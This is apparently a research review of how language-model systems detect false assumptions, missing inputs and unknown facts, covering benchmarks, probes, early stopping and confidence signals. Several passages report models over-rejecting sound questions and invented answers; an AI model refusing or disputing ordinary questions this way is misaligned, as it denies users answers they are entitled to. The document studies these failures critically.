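| Cancer-Myth | 93 of 100 (93%) | 38 of 116 (33%) |
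| Syn-QA² | 277 of 300 (92%) | 222 of 300 (74%) |

A program that always prints "false" would reject every false presupposition and accept no true ones, so the 93% alone doesn't show that a model can tell them apart. Olmo 3, one of the small open models, came close to doing this, rejecting all 100 false presuppositions about cancer and accepting only 20 of the 116 true ones. Gemini's figures are equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.63 for the cancer presuppositions and 0.83 for the synthetic ones. Letting Gemini reason first made it more likely to reject presuppositions, and it then accepted only 25 of the 116 true ones about cancer.

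Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reject what they cannot prove. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it didn't offer "I can't tell" as an answer. If a model's training data doesn't cover Tobermory's post office, the model has no proof that the town had a postmaster, but that doesn't show the town had none. In the basic extract-and-check pipeline, an answer of "false" leads to an instruction to correct the assumption, so the check can introduce a new error by making the system confidently tell a user that something true is false. Kim and colleagues' "not verifiable" label would at least separate assumptions the model can't verify from those that are false.

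The 33% may also be too harsh. One of the normal questions about cancer comes from someone whose pregnant wife has breast cancer. Her oncologist advised ending the pregnancy. The annotator recorded the presupposition that ending a pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. This is doubtful as a general statement, so a model could reasonably reject it. Nobody separately checked whether the presuppositions of the normal questions were correct.

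A second weakness is that finding the right sub-question is still hard when the assumption is subtle. Gemini rejected 93% of the false presuppositions about cancer when it was given them directly, but the full extract-and-check method still missed 41% of the false-assumption questions in that set. Gemini probably did not extract the false assumption, or extracted it in a form that sounded acceptable. On the synthetic set, where each question has one plain assumption, the method missed only 7%, about as expected from the test of single presuppositions.

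### How often would a warning be right?

The value of a check depends on how common false assumptions are. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and judged that about 13% contained a false assumption. Suppose that 1,000 questions arrive in that proportion, so that 130 have a false assumption and 870 are normal, and that the system checks one assumption in each. Gemini's two pairs of rates for single presuppositions then give:

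| | With the Cancer-Myth rates | With the Syn-QA² rates |
|---|---|---|
| False assumptions flagged | 121 of 130 | 120 of 130 |
| True assumptions flagged | 585 of 870 | 226 of 870 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17%, about one in six | 35%, about one in three |
| Questions that pass | 294 | 654 |

The two checks catch almost the same number of false assumptions, but they differ in how they treat the 870 normal questions. There are so many normal questions that even a moderate rate of false alarms would make false alarms far outnumber correct flags. With the cancer rates, the system would let through fewer than a third of all questions.

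This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. It applies rates for single presuppositions to whole questions, and rates from cancer questions and artificial questions to everyday chat. Real questions often have several assumptions, and each additional check brings another chance of a false alarm.

The results for whole answers vary more between datasets. If 13% of questions contained a false assumption, only about one in five of the extract-and-check method's challenges would be correct at its Cancer-Myth rates, compared with about three in five at its (QA)² rates and three in four at its CREPE rates. False alarms are evidently a smaller problem with natural questions. But Gemini's direct answers already challenge most of the false assumptions in (QA)² and CREPE. Compared with answering directly, checking at the CREPE rates would lead Gemini to accept about 4 fewer false assumptions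 per 1,000 questions but dispute about 35 more normal questions. At the (QA)² rates, it would accept about 5 fewer and dispute about 52 more.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by averaging the grades, with false-assumption questions counting for 13%. Direct answering scores best and the yes-or-no prompt worst, but one other method nearly matches direct answering, with an average of about 4.6 out of 5. This method uses an automatic tool to improve the prompt with both kinds of question. It raised the share of false assumptions about cancer that Gemini fully corrected from 29% to 50%, while the share of normal questions Gemini answered without any challenge fell only from 100% to 96%. The trade-off between correcting false assumptions and answering normal questions is therefore strong but not fixed. When the tool was tuned on false-assumption questions alone, Gemini fully corrected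 97% of the false assumptions but answered only 21% of the normal questions without challenging them.

### When checking is more worthwhile

The 13% is a rough figure because it comes from only 100 questions, and the true share in WildChat could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%. Annotators disagreed on 15% of the labels, which is more than the share of questions they found to contain a false assumption. They also discarded questions they could not judge without expert knowledge, and users may be mistaken most often in those questions.

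Other estimates vary with the source and the definition. Yu and colleagues found false assumptions in 25% of Reddit questions, where people ask about things that puzzle them. Wang and colleagues also cite 21% from Kim and colleagues, but that is a share of *unanswerable* questions. Those make up about half the dataset, so the share of all questions is nearer 11%, and it includes assumptions that were only unverifiable, not shown to be false. Yu and colleagues, using a stricter definition, put the share in the same dataset below 5%.

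Wang and colleagues expect higher rates of false assumptions in medicine and law, where lay users know less. If a quarter of the questions had false assumptions, the flags in the illustration would be right 32% of the time at the cancer rates and 54% at the synthetic ones. The balance of harm also changes, because a patient who believes a myth about treatment may come to serious harm if the model accepts it, while an unnecessary challenge to a sound question mostly wastes time. Such a challenge can also do harm if it makes the patient doubt correct advice.

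Better evidence can reduce the false alarms. On the synthetic set, Gemini accepted 76% of the true presuppositions with web search, the best result there, compared with 74% from memory and 68% with four retrieved passages. Web search did not help on the cancer set, where Gemini accepted 31%.

Search made a much larger difference to the yes-or-no method. On the search-engine queries of (QA)², web search cut the share of normal questions that Gemini disputed from 86% to 16%, but raised the share of false assumptions it accepted from 3% to 15%. Overall, this made Gemini better at telling the two kinds of question apart, although answering directly without search had worked slightly better. On Cancer-Myth, search cut false alarms from 95% to 1%, but Gemini then accepted 70% of the false assumptions, about as many as when it answered directly. Search had made Gemini less likely to dispute a question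 there, but no better at recognising myths.

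## Can sub-questions show that needed information is missing?

A request with no false assumptions can still be unanswerable because it leaves something out, such as the dog's weight in a question about its prednisone dose. To catch this, a sub-question has to check whether a needed input is available. The input may be missing from the problem itself or from the documents that the system supplies with it.

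### A sum with one number removed

A bakery fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each. It sells 20 rolls before noon and 31 after noon. How many are left? The answer is 72 − 20 − 31 = 21. Now change "20 rolls" to "some rolls" and list what the answer needs:

| Sub-question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How many trays did the bakery fill? | 6 | Stated |
| How many rolls were on each tray? | 12 | Stated |
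| How many rolls did it bake? | 72 | 6 × 12 |
| How many did it sell before noon? | Unknown | Neither stated nor derivable |
| How many did it sell after noon? | 31 | Stated |
| How many are left? | 41 minus the morning sales | Depends on the unknown |

The fourth sub-question fails, and the last one fails only because it depends on the fourth. The system can therefore ask the user the fourth sub-question. A direct answer could hide that information is missing, since a model that ignores the morning sales gets 41, and one that makes up a figure for them could get any number from 0 to 41.

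The check can also raise false alarms. If the problem says that the bakery sold 31 rolls after noon, "11 more than before noon", the reader can work out the morning figure, but a check that only looks for the number in the text would wrongly report it missing. The price of a roll is also not stated, but the answer doesn't depend on it. And a problem about a week's sales doesn't have to state that a week has seven days. A good check has to determine whether the answer depends on the value and whether the reader can derive it or already knows it.

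### Picking the question that fills the gap

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) turned this idea into a test. It describes a problem as a set of variables, the rules that connect them, the values already known, and a target. The problem is underspecified if the rules and known values do not determine the target. In the paper's simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The rule is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁, where *x*₀ is the number of eggs at the start, *x*₁ is the number eaten and *y* is the number left. The problem gives *x*₁ = 1, so the model should ask for *x*₀. This differs from an ambiguous request, such as the one about the EU's "founding members", where each reading has an answer.

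Every underspecified problem in the test lacks exactly one needed value, and the model chooses from a list of possible questions. The maths problems are school exercises, written in words or as equations, from which people removed a value. The logic problems give rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and leave out one of her traits. In the planning problems, the model has to find the shortest way to rearrange some blocks, and one fact about their starting arrangement may be missing.

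The table shows how often three models chose a correct question when given no examples. The last row is for a simple program that searches the rules up to ten steps deep.

| | Maths in words | Maths in equations | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 98% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85% | 97% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 95% | 30% | 8% |
| Search program | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 94% |

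Some of the gap between the columns comes from the number of options. The maths problems have an average of three to four options, the logic problems 38 and the planning problems 46. The models also had more rules to follow in the logic problems, and their accuracy there fell as the chains of rules grew longer.

A model that can solve a complete problem may still fail to choose the question that would supply a missing fact. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of every logic problem, though this is a lenient test because the answers are only true or false. Lucky guesses are less likely in planning, where Li and colleagues kept only the 4,273 problems (of 7,500) that Gemini could solve once it had the missing fact. It chose the right question for only 54% of them. When the models could answer "not sure" in planning, they rarely did.

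These results suggest that a model can find the missing number in a short arithmetic problem, but that a program should search for the missing fact when many facts interact. The model would then only have to translate the request into variables and rules. *QuestBench* did not test that step, because people wrote the translations.

The test is also easier than real use because it supplies the sub-questions, whereas a real system has to write its own. All the maths problems lack a value, so the test doesn't penalise a model that always asks for something, and the maths scores don't measure false alarms. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better on the logic and planning problems.

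### Documents that lack the evidence for one hop

Many systems answer from documents returned by a search, which may miss one of the facts that a multi-hop question needs. To test for this, *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) pairs each of its multi-hop questions with an unanswerable version. One question is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Its sub-questions are where he died (Belfast), which part of the United Kingdom Belfast is in (Northern Ireland), and which currency Northern Ireland uses (the pound sterling).

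In the answerable version of each question, the model receives 20 paragraphs. A few contain the evidence for the hops, and the others cover similar topics. To make the unanswerable version, Trivedi and colleagues chose one hop at random and made sure its answer appeared in none of the paragraphs. If they chose the first hop for the Giles question, no paragraph would mention Belfast, but one might still give Northern Ireland's currency. The question's wording stays the same, so a model cannot use it to spot the unanswerable version.

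"Unanswerable" here means that the documents don't support an answer. A model that learned about Billy Giles in training could still correctly reply "the pound sterling". Whether that reply is an error depends on whether the system is supposed to answer only from the documents. The labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with the label in 45.

Trivedi and colleagues tested a system that split each question into steps, or hops, and called the question answerable only if every hop had enough evidence. They scored systems on pairs of answerable and unanswerable versions of a question, giving no points unless the system judged both correctly. The hop-by-hop system scored 32.2 out of 100, slightly below the 34.8 of a system that selected the most relevant paragraphs and answered without splitting the question. Training it with the correct decompositions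 raised its score by 7.3 points on a separate set of questions, so bad splits probably explain much of its weakness. It also did worse on questions with more hops. On the answerable versions, its answers scored 57.9 for two hops but only 28.1 for four. These systems are much weaker than today's language models, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that checking every hop works better than checking the whole question.

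*Hi-Q* (2026), a newer system, did much better on a related test. It first tries to answer a question from the documents it has found. If the evidence does not support an answer, it marks the question "unresolved" and splits it into smaller ones. The researchers changed the conditions of 50 MuSiQue questions so that they had no answer, and *Hi-Q* recognised 49 of them as unanswerable. It also wrongly rejected 11 of 100 normal questions, in each case reporting missing or incomplete evidence. If one question in ten were unanswerable and these rates held, about half of the questions *Hi-Q* rejected would be answerable. The samples are small, and changing a question's conditions may leave clearer signs than removing one paragraph, so the score of 49 out of 50 does not show how well *Hi-Q* would do on MuSiQue's own unanswerable half.

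*Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) argues that checking each retrieved passage separately fails on multi-hop questions and that decomposing the question fixes this. For example, a paragraph on Northern Ireland's currency does not mention Billy Giles, so it looks irrelevant until the earlier hops have been answered. But the paper's best-case result relies on MuSiQue's own decompositions, and the researchers did not run the decomposed check in a complete system.

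### Do reasoning models notice the gap by themselves?

Reasoning models already work through problems in steps, so they might notice a missing input without a separate list of sub-questions. The studies in the rest of this section test whether they do. None of the studies splits requests into explicit sub-questions, so they give only indirect evidence of how well sub-questions would detect missing information.

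Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with missing details, false assumptions and outdated answers. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, they compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where the training improved the models' answers.

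For some of the maths and science questions, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. The bakery problem would become just "How many are left?", which leaves out far more than one number. The reasoning models still often invented the missing details. Giving one of them, s1.1, a larger reasoning budget made its answers to normal questions more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one maths set and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear trend.

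Kirichenko and colleagues also followed a model called Tülu through its later stages of training. Training generally improved abstention on other kinds of unanswerable question but made it worse when details were missing. The sharpest drop came when the model learned to imitate example answers, possibly because few of the examples involved incomplete requests. A prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models and added few unnecessary abstentions. Another language model graded all the replies, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time.

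In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested five open reasoning models on maths problems with deleted information and other defects. Their prompt told the models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Sometimes they invented the information they needed, such as a $9.99 handling charge. At other times they kept returning to the defect until they ran out of space.

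Two kinds of evidence suggest that the models had detected the defect. First, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had kept repeating its reasoning, it could abstain correctly at one of these points. It could often explain the defect too, but the prompt asked why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that something was wrong. The second kind of evidence avoids this problem because it comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, the probes correctly distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems more than 80% of the time in most of the models.

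Liu, Liu and colleagues then used the probe to decide when to intervene. When it indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the system inserted a strict instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if any step relied on missing information. The table gives results for 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems, before and after | Gave the right reason, after | Solved answerable problems, before and after |
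|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 53% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 62% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 63% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 64% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 69% | 67% → 65% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B correctly abstained 150 more times and gave seven fewer correct answers. The "right reason" column matters for a system designed to ask the user for the missing value, because a bare "I don't know" doesn't identify which value to ask for.

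Much of the effect came from the instruction, because cutting the reasoning short does not help if the model still responds as if it must give a number. When the researchers left the instruction out and only made the models finish early, Qwen3-8B invented answers to 30% of the unanswerable problems, up from 17% with no intervention.

A system without access to a model's internal activity can ask the model for provisional answers during its reasoning and intervene when it answers "I don't know". This raised Qwen3-8B's abstention to 67%, compared with 75% for the probe, and lowered its accuracy on answerable problems by less than one percentage point. Of these methods, it is the closest to asking a sub-question.

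### Watching for written doubt

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, look for signs of missing information in the text a model writes as it reasons. They compiled 102 phrases typical of reasoning about incomplete problems, such as "impossible to determine" and "without the details". Every 250 tokens, their program divides the number of these phrases by the length of the text so far, and it stops the model if the result is too high.

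To decide what is too high, the program first runs the model on normal problems and records the highest value that each one reaches. The designer then picks a limit that only a small share of them exceed, such as 5%. This guarantees few false stops if later problems resemble the normal ones used to set the limit. Xie, Wang and colleagues set the limit on one collection of school maths problems and tested the method on four sets, three of which came from other sources. Averaged over 12 reasoning models, their more sensitive version gave these results:

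| Question set | Ill-posed problems stopped | Normal problems stopped | Tokens saved on ill-posed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 71% | 5% | 63% |
| UMWP | 49% | 6% | 41% |
| MiP | 73% | 3% | 68% |
| MMLU (maths) | 75% | 3% | 70% |

The method caught fewer ill-posed problems in UMWP because many models finished their reasoning before the first check at 250 tokens. Telling the models to answer only if confident, or to criticise unreasonable problems, was far less effective, with the models abstaining on between 0.5% and 15% of the ill-posed problems.

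Xie, Wang and colleagues also tried the kind of probe that Liu, Liu and colleagues used. On MMLU's maths questions, it stopped Qwen3-14B on 95% of the ill-posed problems but also on 41% of the normal ones. Their own method stopped the model on 86% of the ill-posed problems and 6% of the normal ones. A probe can evidently learn features of its training problems that are of little use on other problems, so the small losses in the intervention study may not carry over to other kinds of question.

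Counting doubtful phrases works with any model that shows its reasoning, but it does not identify the missing input. After a stop, the system could list the inputs the question requires as sub-questions to find out what to ask the user. Xie, Wang and colleagues did not test this and left the next step to the system's designer.

### When search makes things worse

A system with a search tool may search for a missing input even when no search can supply it, as with the dog's weight. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured how search affects correct answers and abstention on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Across nine models, search raised the share of answerable questions answered correctly from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper reports these as relative changes of 24.0%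 and 12.8%.

Questions with missing or ambiguous details were the hardest, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the state. The models abstained on only 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it. More reasoning did not help. At its highest reasoning setting, o4-mini abstained on 45.4% of all the unanswerable questions, compared with 46.6% at its lowest, while using nearly three times as many resources per correct response.

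The effect of search depended on which documents it returned. For unanswerable questions, the models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when all the retrieved documents seemed to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when all of them indicated that there was no answer. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for these questions indicated that there was no answer. So when an input is missing, a search that returns plausible but irrelevant figures can be worse than one that returns nothing.

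Xie, Gopinath and colleagues also had six of the models judge whether a question was answerable before answering it, using a single check on the whole request without a list of inputs. This raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 61.5% but lowered accuracy on answerable questions from 71.4% to 69.9%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on those questions fell by about six percentage points, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose slightly. If a correct abstention is worth as much as a right answer, the check helps on average only when more than about 12% of users' questions are unanswerable.

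## Does a model know whether it knows the answer to a single sub-question?

Suppose a system asks a model who the first postmaster of Tobermory was, and the model replies with a name. The question contains no false assumption and includes all the information needed to answer it, so the checks described so far would accept the answer even if the model had made up the name. The system needs another way to detect invented answers.

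### Five signals

Researchers use five main signals, which differ in cost and in how much access to the model they require.

| Signal | How the system gets it | What it requires | A common way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number from 0 to 100 with its answer | Text only | The numbers cluster at a few extreme values |
| Follow-up question | Ask "Are you sure?" | A second call | The model tends to say yes |
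| Probability of the words | Read how probable each token was when the model wrote it | Token probabilities, which some commercial services don't return | A correct answer with several possible wordings can score low |
| Agreement | Ask several times, with some randomness, and compare the answers | Many calls | The model repeats the same mistake |
| Internal activity | Look for patterns inside the model that go with right or wrong answers | Access to the model itself | Patterns learned from one kind of question may not suit another |

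A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, but it is crude. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Self-DC*, asked two OpenAI models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 0 in more than 65% of cases and above 90 in about 20%. GPT-4o mini also favoured the extremes, answering 90 in about 35% of cases. Values in between, such as 61 or 82, were rare, so moving the confidence cut-off from 60 to 70 would change few decisions.

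A model's "yes" to a follow-up question about whether it is sure it knows something is weak evidence that it does. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, whether it was sure it knew a particular film, song, city or basketball player. The model leaned towards "yes" even for items about which it had got every tested fact wrong.

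Token probabilities give a finer scale, but the system has to combine them into one score. Suppose a model answers "The University of Glasgow" and gives the four words probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.30. The average is about 0.8, which looks fairly safe, but only because the first three words were easy to predict. The lowest value, 0.30, belongs to "Glasgow", the word that identifies the university. A low value can also come from a choice of wording. A model that knows who the first American president was may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so neither first word looks certain.

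Self-consistency treats agreement among repeated answers as confidence. Differences in wording don't affect this measure if the system groups answers by meaning. One version, semantic entropy, measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. However, repeated sampling requires several model calls for every sub-question, and it detects doubt only if the model's guesses vary.

### Asking a model to grade its own answers

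Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which used two measures to test Anthropic's models with up to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that a particular answer is true. To measure it, the researchers let the model answer a question, then show it the question again with its answer as a "proposed answer" and ask whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)". It shows how strongly the model leans towards true or false, which the chosen letter alone would not show.

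P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes any answer. Producing this estimate requires extra training. The researchers had the model answer each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they trained an added output of the model to give that question a score of about two-thirds.

Under good conditions, answers that the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Without examples in the prompt, though, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. Adding 20 worked examples from the same kind of task mainly improved calibration and had less effect on how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, more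 for short answers than for computer programs or worked maths solutions. Sub-questions mostly have short answers, so they should be among the easier cases.

Two other results are less encouraging for self-checks. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them, so a large model has a harder task when it grades its own answers. When the researchers replaced one option in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", the largest model chose that option too rarely and its accuracy fell. Such a model may well avoid "I don't know" too.

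P(IK) separated trivia questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but it did not always generalize to other tasks. The table gives its AUROC for the largest model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia alone | Trained on trivia and three other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
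| School maths problems, absent from both training sets | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The three other tasks were arithmetic, predicting last words and writing programs. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was not much better than chance on the last-word task, where its scores were low for nearly everything. A decomposition often mixes kinds of sub-question, such as a name, a date and a calculation, so a designer would have to test the signal on each kind.

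P(IK) did rise when the prompt included a relevant document, although the training had not included any documents. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

A high P(IK) doesn't always mean that the model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues note that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three times in four by picking at random. The same problem affects yes-or-no sub-questions, such as those that check an assumption, because random guessing gets about half of them right.

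P(IK) may also measure how hard a question is in general rather than what this particular model has learned. To test this, the researchers compared two models, A and B, of equal size and similar ability but trained on different text. On questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. Each model was more confident than the other on the questions that only it answered correctly, but by only five to seven percentage points. General difficulty is probably enough to mark the Tobermory question as doubtful, but it is less useful for an ordinary-looking question whose answer this model has not learned.

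### What later training does to the signals

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models trained only to predict text. Chat assistants go through further training, which can distort their confidence. When they tested a version trained on human feedback, its calibration looked very poor. A single adjustment that made all its probabilities less extreme largely fixed this on three sets of questions.

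For a true-or-false judgement, this kind of adjustment changes the numbers but not their order. AUROC depends only on the order, so it cannot reveal overconfidence, as Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. A high AUROC shows that some cut-off will work reasonably well, but the designer still has to find it, and it can differ between models. In the *Self-DC* experiments, the best setting for average token probability was 0.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.6 for GPT-4o mini on the same questions.

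Changing the scale won't fix every distortion, such as the weaker signals that Zhang, Wang and colleagues often found in 2026 after training for accuracy. But answer confidence was still useful for judging attempted answers in the small models that Wagner tested the same year. The 2022 result therefore still holds to some extent in newer small models, but a designer cannot assume that a signal will remain useful after the next round of training.

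### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

Some evidence comes from models' internal activity. Ferrando and colleagues studied this activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks it into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They labelled an item known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they left out the rest.

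Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. A "known" feature was active for Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, and an "unknown" feature was active for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of item.

These features also affect what the model does. The researchers put questions about 100 unknown items to the chat version of Gemma 2 while they strengthened or removed a feature. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline to answer almost every time, and removing it made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller effect, but it could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and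 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features seem to work partly by controlling how strongly the model attends to the player's name. Later parts of the model retrieve facts about a player by drawing on information gathered at the end of the name. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced attention to the name, even for players the model knew.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A "can't answer" response is on by default, and features for familiar names switch it off. The researchers suggest that many invented answers arise when a name is familiar enough to switch off this response but the model lacks the fact needed to answer.

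The Tobermory question has this risk. Many travel pages describe the town, so a model may well recognise its name, which could switch off "can't answer" even if the model has never learned who ran the post office. The labels in the Gemma study allow for the same gap, because the study counted an item as known once the model got two facts about it right, whatever else the model didn't know. Recognition therefore suggests that the model knows something about the topic, but not necessarily the answer. Splitting a question doesn't remove the problem, because the first sub-question often contains the famous name.

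Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts whether the answer to a specific question will be wrong. In an earlier Gemma chat model, the best one had an AUROC of 0.73 when measured just before the model began its answer, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable. The feature was also active on news text about things nobody had established yet, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

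### Wrong answers given with high certainty

All these signals assume that a model is less certain when it is wrong. That holds on average, but *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) reports many exceptions, even on questions whose answers the models knew.

The researchers started with questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly when asked plainly, then put the same questions into longer prompts. One prompt began with a message from a child who wanted help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. The models got some of the questions wrong in these settings. Missing knowledge could not explain the errors, because the models had already answered the same questions correctly.

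The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still passed the cut-off. Many right answers failed it, and a stricter cut-off would have blocked more of them.

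Models trained to follow instructions assigned higher probabilities to their wrong answers than the basic versions did. For the basic version of Mistral 7B, about 20% of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The probabilities of right answers may have risen too, so this shift alone doesn't show that probability had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. But a cut-off of 0.5 would accept many more wrong answers from the instruction-trained version. Using a larger model didn't help either, since Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters gave its wrong answers about the same probabilities as the 9-billion version did, and sometimes slightly higher ones.

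Repeated sampling did worst. Simhi and colleagues compared it with two other ways of withholding doubtful answers, and it let the most errors through.

Some questions evidently lead a model to make these confident errors under different prompts. With Mistral on trivia questions, the child prompt and the student prompt each produced a set of wrong answers with high first-token probability. Of all the questions in either set, 28% were in both, compared with about 5% for sets of errors picked at random.

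The range of 10% to 40% comes from prompts chosen because they caused errors, and only from questions the model could answer, so it is not an estimate for ordinary use. The study also leaves out cases where the model has learned something false. Those may be worse, because the model would have no correct memory to counter the mistake.

Splitting a question might help a model recover a fact that it got wrong in a longer prompt, because a short, separate sub-question resembles the plain setting in which the models had answered correctly. But the model might repeat the mistake if the sub-question carries over the user's framing. Simhi and colleagues did not test either possibility.

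### Self-DC: memory, search or a further split

Is the person who was president of the United States in 2024 the same one as in 2018? A model whose training data ended in 2020 could know who was president in 2018 but would need a search for 2024. *Self-DC* was built for such mixed questions and uses a confidence score to choose among three actions:

- If the score is high, the model answers from memory, first writing a short background passage and then using it to answer.
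- If the score is low, the system searches the web and the model answers from the results.
- If the score is in between, the model splits the question, and the system treats each sub-question in the same way.

With a centre of 0.6 and a margin of 0.1, for example, the system answers from memory if the score is 0.7 or more, searches if it is 0.5 or less, and splits the question if it is in between. To prevent endless splitting, the system also searches when a split produces only one sub-question or when it reaches a set number of rounds, normally three.

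The researchers tested it on 500 questions that combined older facts with events from after the models' training. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, which also graded the answers.

| Method | Answers judged correct | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer from memory | 46.4% | 0 |
| Self-DC with stated confidence | 53.8% | 78 |
| One search for every question | 55.4% | 500 |
| Self-DC with token probabilities | 56.4% | 468 |
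| Repeated searches while reasoning | 64.6% | About 1,500 |

With token probabilities, *Self-DC* got only five more questions right than searching for every question did, and it saved only 32 searches. The version with stated confidence achieved most of the gain from searching with about a sixth of the searches. Some of that gain may come from splitting the questions rather than from the confidence signal. Neither version came close to the method that searched repeatedly.

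On a second set of 500 questions about changing facts, *Self-DC* answered 66.4% correctly when it used token probabilities and 59.8% when it used stated confidence. Searching once per question got 63.4% right.

When Wang, Xue and colleagues widened the middle range of scores that leads to a split, accuracy fell steadily. With token probabilities, allowing a third round of splitting raised accuracy from 52.4% to 56.4%, but a fourth lowered it to 55.3%. Of the errors they examined, 40% involved repeated sub-questions, another 13% involved irrelevant or incorrect ones, and a further 13% had a correct split but wrong answers. Many of these errors therefore came from the splits themselves, which a confidence signal for a single fact cannot fix.

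### Thinker: two tests must agree

In *Thinker*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to split a question completely before answering any part of it. For each sub-question that needs a fact, the model first writes an answer from memory. The model then judges whether its answer is true or false, and a program checks the probability of the answer's least probable token against a fixed cut-off. The system keeps the answer only if it passes both tests, and otherwise it searches.

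The researchers chose the lowest token probability over the average because common words are easy to predict whether or not the model knows the fact. As the Glasgow example illustrates, these words raise the average without adding evidence that the model knows the answer.

Requiring an answer to pass two tests makes the system stricter. Suppose each test accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the tests fail independently, both accept 64% of right answers but only 4% of wrong ones. In practice, both tests depend on the same model, so a false claim the model has learned firmly is likely to pass both. If the two tests always made the same mistakes, the second would add nothing.

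Xu and colleagues removed the two tests from the version with 7 billion parameters and left the rest of the system in place. The average share of answers that matched the reference fell from 45.2% to 44.7% over seven sets of questions. The tests had little effect on accuracy, and their main benefit was reducing the number of searches, by 16.0% on the trivia set TriviaQA and 17.8% on the multi-hop set Bamboogle. Because the researchers removed both tests together, the comparison doesn't show what each one adds.

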